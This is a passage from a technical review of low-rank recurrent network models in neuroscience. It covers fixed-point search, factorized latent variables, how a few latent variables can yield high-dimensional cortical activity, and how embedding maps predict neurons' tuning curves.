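In tests on simulated data, a second network recovered both the oscillation and the noise level of a noisy rank-two network, from either continuous signals or spikes. The noise estimate was wrong when the method used too few particles or moved them without using the data.

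The stochastic network showed its clearest benefit on a one-minute EEG recording from 64 scalp electrodes, where it matched the accuracy of an earlier deterministic method with three latent variables instead of 16. Pals and colleagues suspect that simple dynamics with noise describe these data better than complicated deterministic chaos. The number of latent variables that seem necessary to model a recording therefore depends partly on whether the model includes noise.

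They also fitted a rank-three network to about 850 seconds of spikes from rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. The spikes it generated had realistic rates, timing and correlations between neurons. Its latent variables oscillated at the same frequency as the local field potential (the combined electrical activity around the electrodes), although the model had never received that signal. In rats running along a track, four latent variables inferred from spikes predicted position with an R² of 0.79. A rank-five model of monkey motor cortex, given the target position as an input, predicted reach velocity with an R² of 0.90 and generated plausible activity for directions missing from its training data.

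### Finding every fixed point

Sussillo and Barak's search can miss fixed points, but Pals and colleagues prove that a systematic search finds all of them in low-rank networks with piecewise-linear units, such as ReLUs.

A ReLU unit with threshold h_i is either silent or active. Once we specify which units are active, the network is linear, and solving one set of linear equations gives its fixed point (or, in special cases, a continuous set of them). The solution is a fixed point of the original network only if it makes exactly those units active. With N units there are 2^N patterns to try, which is too many to check in a large network.

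In a low-rank network, however, most of these patterns can never occur. Since x = Mκ, unit i switches on or off where

Σ_p M_ip κ_p = h_i

With two latent variables, the boundary between a unit being active and inactive is a straight line in the plane. N lines cut a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions, each corresponding to one pattern of active units. For 100 units, this allows at most 5,051 patterns out of about 10^30 on/off combinations. For K latent variables, the maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(N, 0) to C(N, K), which grows roughly as N^K. Any part of the currents outside the column space of M decays to zero, so it cannot add fixed points.

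Pals and colleagues used an exact search to find 17 fixed points in a network that remembered one of eight angles. An approximate search that solved the same number of linear systems usually missed some of them. However, the exact search soon requires a lot of computation, since 512 units and five latent variables allow nearly 300 billion regions. It also analyses the fitted network without noise, so it would miss noise-driven behaviour like that of Torre and colleagues' networks.

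### Separating groups of latent variables

The individual latent variables in a low-rank fit have no fixed meaning. If P is any invertible K-by-K matrix, replacing M with MP and E with P⁻¹E leaves W = ME unchanged, but every latent variable becomes a mixture of the old ones. LINT resolves the ambiguity by making the embedding vectors perpendicular, which is convenient but does not ensure that each variable has a separate role.

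Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, look for groups of latent variables that are statistically independent of one another. Variables within a group can interact freely. Their model, FacRNN, advances in discrete time steps:

κ_t = E φ(x_{t−1}) + d + noise

x_t = Mκ_t + c + W_in u_t + noise

where c and d are constant offsets. The first equation acts as the encoder of a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over the latent variables instead of a single value, and the second acts as its decoder. Training maximises

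ELBO − β KL(q(κ) ‖ q(κ₁) q(κ₂) … q(κ_G))

The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, measures how well the model reconstructs the activity, with a penalty for latent distributions that stray far from a standard one. The second term is the partial correlation between the G groups. It compares the joint distribution of all latent variables, q(κ), with what it would be if the groups were independent, and it is zero if they are. The constant β sets the strength of this penalty. After training, the weights split into one part for each group:

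W = M₁E₁ + M₂E₂ + … + M_G E_G

Li and colleagues tested FacRNN on 20 simulated units driven by two independent chaotic systems of three variables each. FacRNN, LINT and an ordinary low-rank network reconstructed the activity about equally well, with R² around 0.85, and recovered similar overall weights. But the partial correlation was about 0.13 for FacRNN and 0.86 for the ordinary network, compared with a true value of about 0.1. Six variables can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, and with the best division some of the simpler methods recovered the latent variables as well as FacRNN did. Trying every division soon becomes impractical, however, since twelve variables can be divided into six pairs in 10,395 ways.

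In recordings of 154 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, FacRNN with two groups of two variables separated horizontal from vertical hand movement with an R² of about 0.8, although it was trained without hand positions. The match was much worse for axes turned by 45°. The eight targets look the same after such a turn, so their layout alone doesn't explain why the groups matched horizontal and vertical axes better. With only one variable per group, R² was about 0.65.

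The method also concentrated the response to air puffs on a mouse's whiskers in one of six groups. But the data were a single trial-averaged sequence of 150 images, which is little evidence that 12 variables are independent. The "units" were pixels, so each embedding weight describes a patch of cortex rather than a neuron.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for horizontal and vertical movement, but a poor one for context-dependent choice, because the computation consists of context acting on motion and colour. Variables can also be statistically dependent without interacting, for example when they receive the same input. The user has to choose the number and size of the groups in advance, although in the simulated data FacRNN tolerated groups that were slightly too large.

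### Is activity a linear function of the latent variables?

The methods make different assumptions about how recorded activity depends on the latent variables:

| Method | Assumed activity | Linear in κ? |
|---|---|---|
| LINT, simulated networks | tanh(Mκ + W_in v) | No |
| LINT, prefrontal recordings | Mκ + W_in v | Yes |
| Latent circuit inference | Qκ | Yes |
| Stochastic network, continuous signals | weighted sum of κ, plus noise | Yes |
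| Stochastic network, spikes | Poisson counts with mean softplus(a_i x_i − b_i), x = Mκ | No |
| FacRNN, main version | Mκ + c + W_in u, plus noise | Yes, apart from the offset |

LINT appears twice because Valente and colleagues compared firing rates φ(x) in simulated networks, but matched the currents x directly to the processed recordings. Dinc and colleagues' objection to flat activity holds in the second case.

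For a single neuron, a linear map rules out a threshold or saturation of its own. Suppose two latent variables each store one bit as +1 or −1, and a neuron has rate 1 when both are +1 and rate 0 otherwise. The best linear fit, including an offset, is

r = 0.25 + 0.25κ₁ + 0.25κ₂

The linear fit predicts 0.75 when both bits are +1, 0.25 when only one is, and −0.25 when neither is. It explains two thirds of the variance, which compares well with the prefrontal fits, but it misses the neuron's main property of responding only when both bits are +1. A spike model with a softplus can capture this with the same two latent variables by placing the neuron's threshold between the input from one positive bit and the input from two.

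A linear method can fit the neuron perfectly if it adds a third latent variable equal to κ₁κ₂. It then attributes the nonlinearity to the network's latent state, although it may belong to the neuron's own response. Latent circuit inference has a similar limitation. Its equation for the large network requires each unit's rectified response to be a weighted sum of the nodes' rectified responses, so any kink in a unit's response must come from a node.

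LINT's prefrontal fits and the main version of FacRNN both treat the recorded activity as x and apply φ to it only when calculating its effect on other neurons. A model neuron's influence can therefore saturate even if its recorded response does not. In a real neuron, the firing rate is already the output, so we should be cautious about using these fits to predict what would happen if someone drove a neuron beyond its usual range.

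In the softplus model, as in the tanh network, a neuron's activity can only rise or only fall as a latent variable increases. The neuron's tuning to an external variable such as position can still have a peak, because the latent variables may follow a curved path as the animal moves.

Linear maps remain popular partly because they make the rest of the analysis easier. With Q, researchers can read the latent variables from the activity at a single moment and translate a change in the small circuit into a change in the large network. Li and colleagues also tried a version of FacRNN with nonlinear encoders and decoders. On spike counts from motor cortex, with two latent variables, this version raised the R² for how well the latent variables tracked hand movement from 0.76 to 0.81, but it no longer provided an explicit weight matrix. The higher R² also doesn't show whether the nonlinear version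 describes individual neurons any better.

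## Why a few latent variables can produce high-dimensional activity

The models in the previous section described recordings with between one and twelve latent variables, but larger recordings seem too high-dimensional for so few. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, measured the responses of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex to 2,800 natural images. They showed each image at least twice, which let them separate the part of the response that depends on the image from the rest. The variance of this part fell slowly across its principal components, with the nth having roughly 1/n as much as the first. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, but the neural power law remained when the researchers removed the one in the images.

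With such a slow decline, the linear dimension depends strongly on the number of neurons recorded. If there were as many components as neurons and the variance of the nth component were exactly proportional to 1/n, reaching 80% of the variance would take about 1,400 components with 10,000 neurons and about 56,000 with a million. *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (Manley, Demas and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings of a million neurons across mouse cortex, in which the dimension kept growing with the number of neurons. About half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the animal's behaviour. The rest had no immediate behavioural correlate, and Manley and colleagues attribute it to an ever-increasing number of internal variables. If they are right, a model with a handful of latent variables leaves out about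 half of the variance.

These measurements are not settled, and they depend on both the estimation method and the stimuli. Pospisil and Pillow (2025), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, used new methods for estimating a spectrum from noisy responses and found that the later components fall off faster than 1/n, which makes the responses substantially lower-dimensional. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reports that the original analysis gave a linear dimension of about 30 for sets of 32 stimuli and about 1,000 for the 2,800 images. This difference is partly unavoidable, because the average responses to 32 stimuli cannot span more than 32 dimensions.

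The estimated dimensionality also depends strongly on the choice of measure. The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the components, is a common alternative to a variance threshold. It equals K if K components share the variance equally, and it gives little weight to a long tail. For the exact 1/n spectrum, it rises only from about 58 with 10,000 neurons to about 126 with a million. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* extrapolates from electrode recordings to larger populations, assuming that the additional neurons covary in the same way as the recorded ones. Under this assumption, the participation ratio grows more slowly than the number of neurons and eventually levels off.

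### A ring of units with two latent variables

These corrections make the puzzle smaller but probably don't remove it. Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, address it with a recurrent network that is simple enough to solve on paper. The network is current-based, with a time constant of 1. Its N units sit at random angles θ_i on a ring, and the connection from unit j to unit i has weight

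(J/N) cos(θ_i − θ_j − Δ)

Each unit outputs 1 if its current is zero or positive and 0 otherwise. The shift Δ is 45°, so a unit most strongly excites those 45° further round the ring. A trigonometric identity shows that the weights have rank two:

cos(θ_i − θ_j − Δ) = cos θ_i cos(θ_j + Δ) + sin θ_i sin(θ_j + Δ)

The embedding weights of unit i are therefore cos θ_i and sin θ_i, and its encoding weights are J cos(θ_i + Δ) and J sin(θ_i + Δ). Let ρ be the length of the vector (κ₁, κ₂) and ψ its angle. After any transients, the current into unit i is

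x_i = κ₁ cos θ_i + κ₂ sin θ_i = ρ cos(θ_i − ψ)

This is positive for units within 90° of ψ, so half of the ring is active at any moment. In a large network, the encoding weights of the active units average out to a vector of length J/π that points 45° ahead of ψ. Schmutz and colleagues set J = π√2, which makes this length √2. The vector then has a component of 1 along (κ₁, κ₂) and a component of 1 at right angles to it. Including the leak, the latent equations are

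dρ/dt = 1 − ρ

dψ/dt = 1/ρ

The length settles at 1 while the angle keeps increasing, so the latent variables go round the unit circle once every 2π time constants. This is a limit cycle, and the input currents trace it in a plane.

The rates, by contrast, span all N dimensions, however large N is, because every unit switches on or off over a full cycle of ψ. The units switch one at a time, and each switch moves the network's state along that unit's axis.

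To find how the variance is distributed over these dimensions, we can write a unit's rate as a function of ψ. It is a square wave, on for half the cycle and off for the other half, and its Fourier series is

r_i = 1/2 + (2/π) [cos(ψ − θ_i) − (1/3) cos 3(ψ − θ_i) + (1/5) cos 5(ψ − θ_i) − …]

Each frequency m takes up two dimensions, one for cos mψ and one for sin mψ. In a large network these are the principal components. Their amplitudes fall as 1/m, so their variances fall as 1/m², which gives a power-law spectrum with exponent 2. Each component in a pair accounts for 4/(π²m²) of the total variance, which is 40.5% for m = 1, 4.5% for m = 3 and 1.6% for m = 5. Schmutz and colleagues derive the same result from the correlations between units, and a simulation with 1,000 units closely matched it. The network has no noise and its dynamics are not chaotic, so neither can explain the spectrum's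 long tail.

Whether this counts as high-dimensional depends on the definition. The first two components contain 81% of the variance, so at the common 80% threshold the linear dimension is two. The participation ratio is three. But capturing 95% of the variance takes nine components, 99% takes about 40 and 99.9% about 400. Schmutz and colleagues call activity high-dimensional if its spectrum has a heavy tail, as this one does. However, this spectrum declines as 1/n², much faster than the 1/n decline in the recordings. The ring shows that two latent variables can produce activity with no limit on its linear dimension, but it doesn't show that two would be enough for a mouse's visual cortex.

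The extra dimensions can be useful to a downstream unit, which could combine the square waves into other functions of ψ. This exact network cannot produce every periodic function, although Schmutz and colleagues mention arbitrary ones. Every unit is in the opposite state half a cycle later, so any two values of a weighted sum of the rates taken half a cycle apart add up to the same constant. A readout of cos 2ψ is therefore impossible. A nonzero threshold would remove this restriction, because each unit would no longer be active for exactly half of the cycle.

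The cosine weights are not essential for the heavy-tailed spectrum. Schmutz and colleagues added a weaker connection pattern with twice the spatial frequency, which raises the rank to four, and the rates had the same spectrum as before. If the two additional latent variables start at zero, they stay there, and in a simulation with 10,000 units they remained close to zero. The rank of the weights is therefore an upper limit on the number of latent variables a network uses at a given time.

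### One spectrum, several possible dimensions

Schmutz and colleagues then asked how the exponent depends on the number of latent variables, which they call d. They dropped the recurrent dynamics and assumed that the latent variables are spread evenly over a unit sphere in d dimensions. Each unit receives a random weighted sum x of them and responds with

φ(x) = [max(0, x + c)]^p

where c is an offset. The power p controls the shape of the response. With p = 0 it is a step, with p = 1 a ReLU, and with p = 2 it curves upwards smoothly from the threshold. They conjecture that the variance of the nth component falls as n^(−α), with

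α = 1 + (2p + 1)/(d − 1)

We can derive the formula roughly by sorting the possible patterns on the sphere by their fineness m, which corresponds to frequency on the ring. The number of patterns up to fineness m grows as m^(d−1), while the variance of each pattern falls as m^(−(d+2p)). Writing the variance in terms of a pattern's rank in this ordering, instead of m, gives the formula. A sharper nonlinearity flattens the spectrum by putting more variance into fine patterns, and more latent variables flatten it by adding patterns at every level of fineness.

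Earlier mathematical results cover steps and ReLUs with no offset. The extension to other values of p and c is a conjecture, but it agreed with simulations of 20,000 units for d between 2 and 4.

The formula gives α = 1 + 1/1 = 2 for steps and two latent variables, as on the ring, and α = 1 + 3/3 = 2 for ReLUs and four latent variables. An analyst who observes an exponent of 2 therefore can't tell whether the network has two latent variables or four without knowing how the units respond to their currents.

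The problem gets worse when α is close to 1, as in the recordings. Solving the formula for d gives

d = 1 + (2p + 1)/(α − 1)

Schmutz and colleagues cite earlier estimates of the exponent: 1.14 for spontaneous activity, meaning activity without a stimulus, and 1.04 for responses to natural images. If neurons respond like step functions, the formula gives about 8 latent variables for spontaneous activity and 26 for natural images. If they respond like ReLUs, it gives 22 and 76. Small errors in the exponent matter, since changing 1.04 to 1.05 reduces 76 to 61. These numbers aren't reliable estimates for the mouse brain, where the latent variables are unlikely to be evenly spread over a sphere and the weights are unlikely to be independent random draws. But they show that a spectrum close to 1/n is compatible with far fewer latent variables than it has components.

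### Flat and curved activity

Dinc and colleagues make the same point from the other direction, by starting with a single latent variable and looking for the highest linear dimension it can produce. They call the surface on which the activity lies flat if its linear dimension equals the number of latent variables, and curved if its linear dimension is larger. Their construction uses one variable κ between 0 and 1 and staggers the thresholds of the units:

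r_i = f(κ − (i − 1)/N)

The function f is zero for negative inputs and at zero, and positive above it, like a ReLU. With three ReLU units, κ = 1/3 gives the rates (1/3, 0, 0), κ = 2/3 gives (2/3, 1/3, 0) and κ = 1 gives (1, 2/3, 1/3). Each of these patterns activates a unit that was silent in the ones before, so it can't be a weighted sum of them. The three patterns therefore span three dimensions, and by the same argument N units span N dimensions. The surface is only a curve, but it bends into a new direction at every threshold. (The proof assumes that κ changes slowly enough for the rates to keep up with it.)

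Principal component analysis might barely detect the additional dimensions, however. If κ spends equal time at all values and there are many ReLU units, the first component accounts for about 96% of the variance, even though the activity spans N dimensions. With step units, the first component accounts for about 61%, and the first three together exceed 80%. The staggered thresholds prove that the number of dimensions has no upper limit, but the variance in the additional dimensions still depends on how sharp the nonlinearity is, as in the formula for α.

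In simulations with more latent variables, Dinc and colleagues obtained much flatter spectra. They drew points from a unit sphere and set each unit's rate to the sine of a random weighted sum of the coordinates. With 50 latent variables, the linear dimension kept growing as the number of units increased to 10,000, with little sign of leveling off. Five to ten latent variables were enough to produce this growth if the embedding weights were larger or the nonlinearity was different.

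The linear dimension also grew with the number of units in low-rank recurrent networks trained to sort a sequence of numbers, but it did not grow with the rank of the weights. These networks were noisy, though, and independent noise in each unit adds dimensions as the network grows, so the nonlinear embedding may not explain all of the increase.

### Variance that appears unrelated to the latent variables

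Manley and colleagues found that half of the variance had no behavioural correlate, which seems harder to reconcile with a few latent variables than the growth in dimension does. Dinc and colleagues reproduced a similar result in a simulation with a ten-dimensional sphere. Only the first ten principal components of the simulated activity were noticeably correlated with the latent variables, and the remaining components contained about half of the variance. Yet the latent variables determined all of the activity, since the simulation had no noise or other input.

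The ring shows how this is possible. On the unit circle, κ₁ = cos ψ, and one of the components for m = 3 is proportional to

cos 3ψ = 4κ₁³ − 3κ₁

This component is an exact function of κ₁, but over a full cycle its correlation with both κ₁ and κ₂ is zero. The same is true of all higher frequencies, so 19% of the variance on the ring is uncorrelated with the latent variables that produce it. A correlation coefficient measures only how well a straight line fits, so it can be zero even for an exact relationship if that relationship is curved.

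High-dimensional activity without linear behavioural correlates is therefore not enough to show that the brain has many internal variables. The simulation doesn't show that it has only a few, either. A sine makes a unit's rate rise and fall repeatedly as its current increases, which neurons usually don't do, and Dinc and colleagues did not fit their simulation to any recording. The cortex also controls and represents a great deal that experimenters don't measure, so Manley and colleagues' interpretation remains plausible. Deciding between the two explanations requires estimating the number of latent variables with a method that allows for the neurons' nonlinearity.

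### The Neural Cross-Encoder

Schmutz and colleagues developed such a method, the Neural Cross-Encoder. It randomly divides the recorded neurons into a source set and a target set and predicts the targets from the sources. A feedforward network with three hidden layers compresses the activity of the source neurons to d numbers, z₁ to z_d. The predicted activity of target neuron i is then

[max(0, Σ_k U_ik z_k + c_i)]^p + r̄_i

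where U_ik is an embedding weight, c_i an offset and r̄_i a baseline. The method learns all of these, along with a single power p for all neurons. To find out how many latent variables a recording requires, one increases d until the predictions stop improving.

Unlike an autoencoder, which reconstructs neurons from their own activity, the Cross-Encoder can't use its latent variables to store noise that is private to single neurons, because one neuron's private noise doesn't help predict another neuron. Each target neuron applies only one simple nonlinearity to a weighted sum of the latent variables, so d is the linear dimension of the neurons' input currents. A decoder with several layers could describe the same activity with fewer variables, but their number would be closer to the intrinsic dimension, which is one for the ring.

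The Cross-Encoder recovered both latent variables, up to scale and a constant shift, from simulated activity of a two-variable ring with ReLU responses. It explained all of the variance with two dimensions (d = 2), while a linear version of the method needed more.

Schmutz and colleagues then recorded about 19,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of three awake mice, over ten sessions. In some sessions the mice saw drifting gratings (moving stripes) in hundreds of directions. In others they saw 1,866 natural images, each shown twice, or grey screens for 10 to 15 minutes. For gratings and images, the method used the source neurons' response to one showing of a stimulus to predict the target neurons' response to another showing. This removes shared activity unrelated to the stimulus, such as the effects of running.

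The table gives the number of latent variables needed to reach 95% of the explainable variance, which Schmutz and colleagues defined as the most that either method could explain with any value of d:

| Condition | Neural Cross-Encoder | Linear method |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting gratings | 5.5 ± 1.2 | 13.9 ± 3.0 |
| Spontaneous activity | 7.0 ± 1.0 | 7.5 ± 2.0 |
| Natural images | 93.9 ± 6.0 | 48.0 ± 13.1 |

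The gratings are the clearest case of a few latent variables producing activity with a higher linear dimension. Some of the inferred variables resembled the sine and cosine of the stimulus angle, as on the ring. The method needed more than these two variables, although they are enough to specify a grating's direction. This may be because many neurons in visual cortex respond to movement in two opposite directions. A threshold applied to a single cosine can't produce two peaks, but adding the sine and cosine of twice the angle would make them possible.

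For spontaneous activity, the two methods needed almost the same number of variables. Schmutz and colleagues conclude that in this condition too, the high-dimensional activity is explained by individual neurons nonlinearly processing low-dimensional latent variables. But a linear model with seven or eight dimensions did about as well, so their results support the claim that a few latent variables are enough but don't support the claim that the nonlinearity matters much. The inferred variables were often strongly correlated with the mouse's running speed, so they may partly reflect how alert the animal was.

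The estimate of seven may also be too low. It comes from predicting 1,000 neurons from 500 others, and variance that neither method could predict does not count as explainable. The estimate could easily miss weak activity patterns that only show up in recordings of hundreds of thousands of neurons, like those of Manley and colleagues. It could also miss the far end of a power-law tail, because the 95% threshold excludes it. Schmutz and colleagues say they did not re-estimate the tail.

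Responses to natural images did not reduce to a few variables. The linear method gave 48 rather than 94 only because it explained less of the variance. In one example session, eight latent variables captured just over half of the explainable variance regardless of encoder size, and 32 captured about 90%. Schmutz and colleagues caution that a low-dimensional model might still exist, because training can get stuck in a poor solution and a typical session provided only about 1,000 training examples. The results for both kinds of stimuli also apply only to a selected minority of neurons. In a typical recording, the stimulus accounted for 49% of the variance in the 1,000 most responsive neurons but only 3% in the 10,000th.

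Even if the figure for natural images is right, it is not strong evidence against low-dimensional recurrent dynamics. In the low-rank networks described earlier, a unit's current is the sum of a recurrent part, Mκ, and a part directly from the input. The Cross-Encoder counts the dimensions of both together. Natural images vary in a huge number of ways, and much of this variety reaches visual cortex from the eyes, so the currents would be high-dimensional even if the recurrent weights had rank two. Spontaneous activity is a better test because there is no changing image, though signals still arrive from elsewhere in the brain. The method also has no equation of motion, so a small d doesn't show that the latent variables form a closed dynamical system.

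Measuring the currents would be a more direct test. Schmutz and colleagues suggest that the weighted sums in their model may correspond to the neurons' synaptic inputs, or to their membrane voltages below the firing threshold. Researchers may soon be able to image voltage in large populations of neurons. If the sums do correspond to these voltages, the voltages should have markedly fewer linear dimensions than the same neurons' firing rates in response to gratings, but should already be high-dimensional in response to natural images.

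## What the latent variables predict about a unit's tuning

The embedding map also predicts a tuning curve for each unit, with the latent variables κ in place of a stimulus. These curves can be compared with recordings of single neurons.

### From the embedding map to a tuning curve

In a rate-based network without input, unit i obeys

τ dr_i/dt = −r_i + f_i(κ), with f_i(κ) = φ(Σ_p m_ip κ_p + b_i)

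If κ stays constant, unit i's rate settles at f_i(κ), so f_i is the unit's tuning curve. The curve depends only on φ and on the unit's own embedding weights and offset, and the rest of the network affects the unit's rate only through κ.

If κ changes, solving the equation gives

r_i(t) = (1/τ) ∫₀^∞ e^(−s/τ) f_i(κ(t − s)) ds

The rate is a weighted average of recent values of f_i, mostly from the last few time constants. When κ changes slowly, this is approximately

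r_i ≈ f_i(κ) − τ df_i(κ)/dt

The last term is the error from reading the rate off the tuning curve. For a tanh unit and a single latent variable, the error never exceeds τ|m_i| times the highest speed of κ. The tuning curve is therefore accurate if κ moves by much less than 1/|m_i| in one time constant. Units with larger embedding weights have steeper tuning curves, so κ must change more slowly for those curves to be accurate. Neurons respond within milliseconds and decisions take much longer, so this condition plausibly holds for many latent variables in the brain.

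In the four-unit example, units 1, 2 and 4 have the tuning curve tanh(2κ). This curve is close to −1 at κ = −1.5, rises steeply from −0.76 at κ = −0.5 to 0.76 at κ = 0.5, and levels off near 1. Unit 3 has an embedding weight of −2, so its curve is the mirror image. Unit 4 has the same curve as units 1 and 2, although its encoding weight is zero.

But the units don't follow these curves when the network moves from the unstable state at κ = 0 to one of its memories. Suppose units 1, 2 and 4 start with the same small rate r and unit 3 starts with −r. The units keep this pattern, so κ = (r₁ + r₂ − r₃)/2 = 1.5r throughout. When κ reaches 0.5, unit 1's rate is 0.33, less than half the 0.76 on its tuning curve. Its rate plotted against κ is a straight line that meets the tuning curve only at the three fixed points. The condition fails because nothing in this network makes κ slower than the units.

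Averaging can hide such errors. If κ rises and falls through each value equally often and at similar speeds, the lags roughly cancel and the average rate is close to f_i(κ). In a decision task, however, κ tends to move outwards from the same starting point on every trial, so the lags have the same direction and remain in the average.

The current-based network doesn't need the slow-change condition, because its rates follow the currents instantly. Once the remainder x_⊥ has decayed, r_i = f_i(κ) holds however fast κ changes.

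### Selective and mixed units

With two latent variables, a tanh unit with embedding weights (2, 0) has the tuning curve tanh(2κ₁). It is selective because it depends only on κ₁. A unit with weights (1, 1) has the tuning curve tanh(κ₁ + κ₂) and mixed selectivity. In the plane of κ₁ and κ₂, each unit's rate is constant along straight lines perpendicular to its vector of embedding weights. With any number of latent variables, the rate of such a unit varies only along the direction of this vector.

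The offset affects how the variables combine. Suppose κ₁ and κ₂ each store one bit as +1 or −1. Without an offset, the unit with weights (1, 1) has a rate of 0.96 when both bits are +1, 0 when they differ and −0.96 when both are −1, so the effects of the two bits add. With an offset of −1, the three rates become 0.76, −0.76 and −0.995. The unit then has a positive rate only when both bits are +1, which is nonlinear mixed selectivity. The embedding weights alone therefore do not determine whether a unit's mixed selectivity is linear or nonlinear.

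Whether a unit counts as selective also depends on the choice of latent variables. We could describe the same network with κ₊ = κ₁ + κ₂ and κ₋ = κ₁ − κ₂. The second unit's curve would then be tanh(κ₊), making it selective, and the first unit's would be tanh(κ₊ + κ₋), making it mixed, although neither unit's activity has changed. Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clarifying and reconciling different perspectives on the structure of the neural code* that many properties of neural codes depend on the choice of variables, and that this is one reason studies of the same question seem to contradict each other.

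An experimenter who varies colour and motion has already chosen the axes, so whether a neuron responds to one or both is a factual question. Some properties of the whole population don't depend on the axes. If every unit's embedding vector points along one of two directions, there is a pair of latent variables for which all units are selective, but no such pair exists if the vectors point in many directions. Vectors that form a single Gaussian cloud still form one after any linear change of latent variables.

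### Why one latent variable gives only monotonic curves

Because tanh is an increasing function, a tanh unit's tuning curve can only rise or only fall as κ increases. The same is true of a linear decoder. With one latent variable, neither model can include a unit that is most active at an intermediate value of κ.

Many neurons have a preferred intermediate value. For example, neurons in visual cortex have bell-shaped tuning curves for orientation, and neurons in the hippocampus can respond most strongly at one place in a room.

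The tanh network can produce such curves if it has more latent variables and they follow a bent path. On the earlier ring, for example, a unit at angle θ_i receives the current cos(ψ − θ_i). With a ReLU and an offset of −0.5, the unit is active only when ψ is within 60° of θ_i, and its activity peaks at θ_i. Its response to κ₁ or κ₂ alone is still monotonic. In general, the current reaches a peak or a trough where the path runs at right angles to the unit's embedding vector, so it can't peak along a straight path, which never changes direction.

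The path doesn't have to be a closed loop. Suppose the quantity of interest is a position s on a line, and the network has the latent variables κ₁ = s and κ₂ = s². A unit with embedding weights (2a, −1) then receives

x_i = 2as − s² + b_i = a² + b_i − (s − a)²

This peaks at s = a, and different units can have different values of a. For a position (x, y) in a room, a third latent variable equal to x² + y² gives each unit a preferred place in the same way. The network has to update this third variable as the position changes. Dinc and colleagues' construction for nonlinear outputs, described earlier, shows that a large enough network can do this.

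The alternative is a richer embedding map, as in the networks with several kinds of connection that Dinc and colleagues define. For example, a unit might subtract one saturating response from another:

f_i(κ) = ½ [tanh(4κ + 2) − tanh(4κ − 2)]

The unit's target rate is 0.96 at κ = 0, 0.5 at κ = ±0.5 and 0.02 at κ = ±1, so its tuning curve is bell-shaped even with only one latent variable. If both kinds of connection use the same encoding weights, the latent dynamics remain closed.

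A bell-shaped tuning curve for a measured variable doesn't show how many latent variables the network has. A ring network needs two to produce such a curve for a single angle, but a unit with a richer embedding needs only one.

### Responses that κ does not predict

When a unit also receives direct input, its target rate is φ(Σ_p m_ip κ_p + input + b_i), and its tuning to κ depends on that input. In the four-unit example, a steady input of 1 to unit 1 shifts its tuning curve left by 0.5. With an input of 3, the unit is so close to saturation that its target rate varies only between 0.96 and 1.00 as κ goes from −0.5 to 0.5. Someone recording the unit under these conditions would conclude that it was not tuned to κ, although its embedding weight is still 2.

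Conversely, a unit with no embedding weights can appear tuned to κ if its input is correlated with κ. In a motion task, for instance, evidence for "right" pushes κ towards the choice "right", so a purely sensory unit will tend to be more active when κ is high. To separate the two effects, we need moments when κ is the same but the input is different, such as those in trials where the animal chose wrongly.

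Recurrent weights outside the low-rank part cause similar problems. In the networks of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, random weights add a deviation to each unit's current κm_i. Suppose κ = 1, the embedding weights have variance 1 and the random weights have strength g = 1. The equations then imply that κm_i accounts for about two thirds of the variance in current across units. In about a fifth of the units, the deviation is large enough to reverse the sign of the current. If the network has no offsets, all activity changes sign when the network switches to the opposite memory, so these units reliably distinguish the two memories but have the opposite preference to the one their embedding weights predict.

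A unit may also respond to something that the model leaves out, such as the animal's level of alertness. This distorts the measured tuning curve if it is correlated with κ, and flattens the curve even if it is independent of κ. For a unit with the curve tanh(2κ), slow fluctuations in current with a standard deviation of 1 reduce the slope of the average response at κ = 0 from 2 to about 1.2. An analyst who ignored these fluctuations would underestimate the embedding weight.

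### One decision variable in premotor cortex

Despite these complications, a single latent variable has explained quite varied responses in at least one brain area. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025) analyses data from the dorsal premotor cortex, an area involved in planning arm movements. Two monkeys looked at a checkerboard of red and green squares and touched the target of the dominant colour whenever they were ready. The average firing rates of some neurons ramped up or down before the movement, but most had more complicated time courses.

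Genkin and colleagues tested whether these neurons all follow one decision variable x and differ only in their tuning to it. Their model is

dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t)

firing rate of neuron i = f_i(x(t))

The latent variable x tends to move downhill in the potential Φ, while white noise ξ of strength D perturbs it. A trial ends when x reaches one of two boundaries, which represent the left and right choices. Earlier methods generally assumed that firing rates change monotonically with the latent variables, but here the potential and the tuning functions can take any smooth shape. The fit uses the times of individual spikes but not the monkey's choices. The firing rate depends only on the current value of x, so the model has no lag.

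They first fitted the model to each neuron separately, with the same tuning function for every stimulus but a different potential for each. The fit converged for 117 of 128 neurons in one monkey and 67 of 88 in the other. The neurons had different time courses, but their fitted potentials were very similar, with a slope leading down to the correct choice and a barrier in front of the wrong one. Allowing a separate tuning function for each stimulus improved the fit only slightly. The stimulus therefore seems to change how the decision variable moves, but not how neurons respond to that variable. This is what the embedding map predicts for units that receive little direct input from the stimulus.

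The model explained a median of 28% of the variation in spike times in the first monkey and 20% in the second. No model of the firing rate could reach 100%, because spikes are irregular even when the firing rate is known exactly. In the neurons where Genkin and colleagues could estimate this irregularity independently, the estimate correlated with the variation that the model left unexplained (r = 0.80 and 0.73). They conclude that the model captures nearly all of the explainable variation, although a correlation alone doesn't show that the irregularity is as large as the unexplained variation.

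Neurons with the same potential could still follow different trajectories on the same trial. Genkin and colleagues therefore fitted the model to groups of neurons recorded together, requiring each group to share one trajectory. This fit converged in 24 of 30 sessions and explained almost as much of the variation as the separate fits, with medians of 25% against 27% in the first monkey and 15% against 19% in the second. In a stricter test, they predicted each neuron's spikes from the decision variable inferred from the other neurons. In the first monkey, this worked better than using the neuron's own average firing rate for that choice and difficulty. In the second, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

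The inferred variable also predicted the monkeys' choices, with a median accuracy of 90% in one monkey and 73% in the other. These predictions were more accurate than those of a decoder that Genkin and colleagues trained specifically to predict choices from spike counts.

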